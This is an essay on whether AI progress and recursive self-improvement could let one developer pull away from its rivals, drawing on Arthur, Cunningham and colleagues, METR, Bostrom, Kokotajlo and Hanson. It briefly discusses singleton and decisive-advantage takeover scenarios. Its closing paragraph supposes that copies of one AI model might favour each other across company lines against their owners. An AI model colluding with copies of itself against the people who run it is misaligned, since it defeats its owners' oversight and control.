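Increasing returns favour the competitor that gets ahead, which may not be the one that started first. *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile on a Santa Fe Institute website, mentions that Facebook beat Myspace and that Google beat Yahoo and AltaVista. Both winners entered the market after the rivals they beat.

Arthur's result also depends on returns continuing to rise. In the first example, if popularity could add at most 2 points to a model, writers would still prefer B however popular A became, and both models would keep their buyers. Lasting differences between customers have a similar effect. Arthur notes that two cotton-spinning machines shared the market into the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different qualities of cotton.

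In the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), buyers choose once and never switch, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. AI customers often pay several suppliers, and a developer with enough money can cut its price to break a rival's lead. These differences make lock-in less likely. But Arthur points out that buyers who try to guess which product others will choose can make lock-in worse.

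### When does a lead widen?

A head start does not by itself produce a growing advantage. Suppose the size N of each lineage changes at the rate

dN/dt = rNᵖ

If p is 1, the growth rate per copy is r at any lineage size. Larger lineages grow faster per copy if p is above 1 and more slowly if p is below 1. The table shows two lineages that obey the same equation with r = 0.1 per month. A starts at size 2 and B at size 1.

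| p | A ÷ B at start | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 22 |

With p at 1.2, the equation implies that A becomes infinite after about 44 months, so something must weaken the feedback before then, though the lead could still become enormous first.

In the last case, B stays about six and a half months behind A because it follows the same path from a later start. The gap in size can therefore grow even while the delay stays constant. Imitation may shorten the delay, as it seems to have done for open-weight models, but under accelerating growth even a short delay can become a large disadvantage.

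### Does AI research feed on itself?

The feedback that could matter most is AI speeding up AI research. A developer with better models might improve the next generation faster than its rivals do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current estimate of this feedback's strength. The paper examines whether AI progress could undergo *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning acceleration without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

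Their central condition is that the product of three quantities must be above 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. (Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing to train a model to a given standard.) Efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, so this ratio is about 1. The second is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, about 6.5, measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

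Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the product of the three quantities is about 0.6 instead of 1. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in another survey of technical workers, would imply only about 4 per cent a point.

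The estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. If all of the fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, recent models would have added 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. But if research effort has been growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is half as large and the threshold rises to about 31 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point has been increasing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a note for the evaluation group METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose".

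Rapid progress does not show whether an early leader could shut out every rival. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that progress can be fast without self-amplifying feedback, and that a system can become self-amplifying before the acceleration is visible.

### Evidence for and against a stronger loop

Most of the evidence for a strong loop comes from developers' own reports. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, summarizes Anthropic's claims that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal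 coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

These companies benefit from appearing to improve quickly, and outsiders cannot check most of the underlying data. The figures also measure different things. More code may not mean more discoveries, and a share that grows 100-fold can still be small if it began near zero. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending shows how much researchers use the agents, but not how much the agents contribute.

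An independent test by METR gave less support to the strong view. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that METR estimated the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. According to The Decoder, AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest. The test was demanding because people had already found most of the easy gains, but AI developers face much the same situation with their own best methods.

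*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to apple-picking robots to measure how far the agents get beyond the low-hanging fruit. If the agents only collect the easy gains sooner, a leader gets a burst of progress and then slows. Shortages of computing, data or human judgement could also weaken the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Uneven progress could weaken it too, if AI becomes very good at optimizing algorithms but not at the work customers pay for. A leader could then pull ahead in research without displacing rivals from the market.

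### Money, users and copies

The calibration leaves out feedback through money. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat this loop as already operating inside individual companies. In their fuller model, the loops through money would need to add about 0.4 to the research loop's 0.6 to reach the threshold. They have no estimate of how much these loops add, so the 9 per cent figure does not rule out a leader pulling away. Investors also fund laggards, which weakens the leader's advantage.

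User data could also help a leader, because each conversation may show where a model fails, but its value is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data. They cite one researcher who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, and others who think data will not be the main limit.

Economies of scale among copies are more certain, but they level off. The developer in the earlier example, which spent $100 million a year on training, had to charge far more when it sold little work. But at 800 million hours a year, training adds only about 12 cents to the cost of each hour, and a rival that spends the same on training but sells half as many hours pays only about 12 cents more per hour. Fixed training costs can therefore limit the market to a few large lineages without reducing it to one.

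OpenAI's early lead in business use did not last, by Menlo's estimates, but a stronger research loop could make a future lead harder to overturn.

### Predictions for the long run

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. He expects life from Earth to form one eventually. One argument is that people have organized themselves in ever larger groups throughout history. Another, which he developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that AI could progress so rapidly that the first project to reach advanced AI gains a decisive advantage before others catch up. In the case with p at 1.2, a lead of months could be enough. This second argument depends on the feedback staying strong for long enough, and on rivals being unable to copy,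 buy or seize what the leader has.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, gave a single project a more than 30 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage, even if AI resembled a much faster Industrial Revolution. He argued against the view that progress will spread among many projects and that coalitions will counterbalance whichever project is ahead. He later added that his original argument contained a big mistake, so the estimate deserves little weight.

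In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects extreme concentration without a single ruler. His subject is *ems*, computer emulations of particular human brains, which owners can copy in unlimited numbers. He calls all the copies of one person a clan and predicts that most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive clans, because training one em and then copying it spreads the cost of training over many workers, and because employers will prefer the few types whose reputations they know. The economy might double every few weeks, but Hanson does not infer that one clan would take it over.

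On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared clans with brands. In 83 per cent of 48 product categories with usable estimates, a few large firms held most of the market, but no brand in the data had more than 75 per cent. He guessed that most ems would come from a few hundred clans and that probably none would exceed a third of the total. If none did, the effective number of clans would be at least three. The one-third limit is a judgement, since some brands in his data exceeded it.

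Hanson's case for many clans also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to reorganize an em, beyond a limited set of adjustments. A clan that is good at law therefore cannot acquire another clan's talent for engineering. This assumption does not fit current AI. Developers can retrain a model on the tasks at which it loses, so talents would protect AI lineages less than they protect clans.

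Hendrycks uses an argument from selection to predict that competition will continue. He and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether rivals catch up faster than a leader can use its advantage. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate favours Hendrycks for now, but only weakly, because it averages over the past and leaves out feedback loops through money.

### Many lineages, one power

None of these predictions is only about the number of lineages. A lineage can persist with a negligible share, and one owner can run several lineages. A singleton could even be a world government that keeps many kinds of AI. The table gives the effective number of lineages and the effective number of owners in four invented cases.

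| Case | Lineages | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lineages with separate owners, one holding 91% of computing power and the others 1% each | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| One lineage, which five equal rivals each run | 1 | 5 |
| Five equal lineages, all with the same owner | 5 | 1 |
| Five equal lineages with five equal owners | 5 | 5 |

In the first case, all ten lineages might pass the growth-when-rare test, but the nine small ones together would have only a tenth of the leader's computing power. Stable coexistence would not give them any way to restrain the leader.

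Even the effective number can be a misleading guide to power. Two smaller owners who cooperate can outweigh the largest when the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent, but not when they are 60, 20 and 20, although the effective number falls only from 2.9 to 2.3. To form a coalition, the smaller owners must also notice the danger in time and prefer resisting the leader to joining it.

The second case is already possible with open-weight models, since competing companies can run the same one. The owners may restrain one another over money or territory, but they are all exposed to any hidden flaw in the model. Hanson expects a related problem among ems, whose clans are separate from the firms they work for. Copies of one person might favour each other across company lines, so he thinks firms would need strong rules against nepotism. If copies of an AI model were similarly loyal to each other, each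 owner's copies might side with those working for its rivals.
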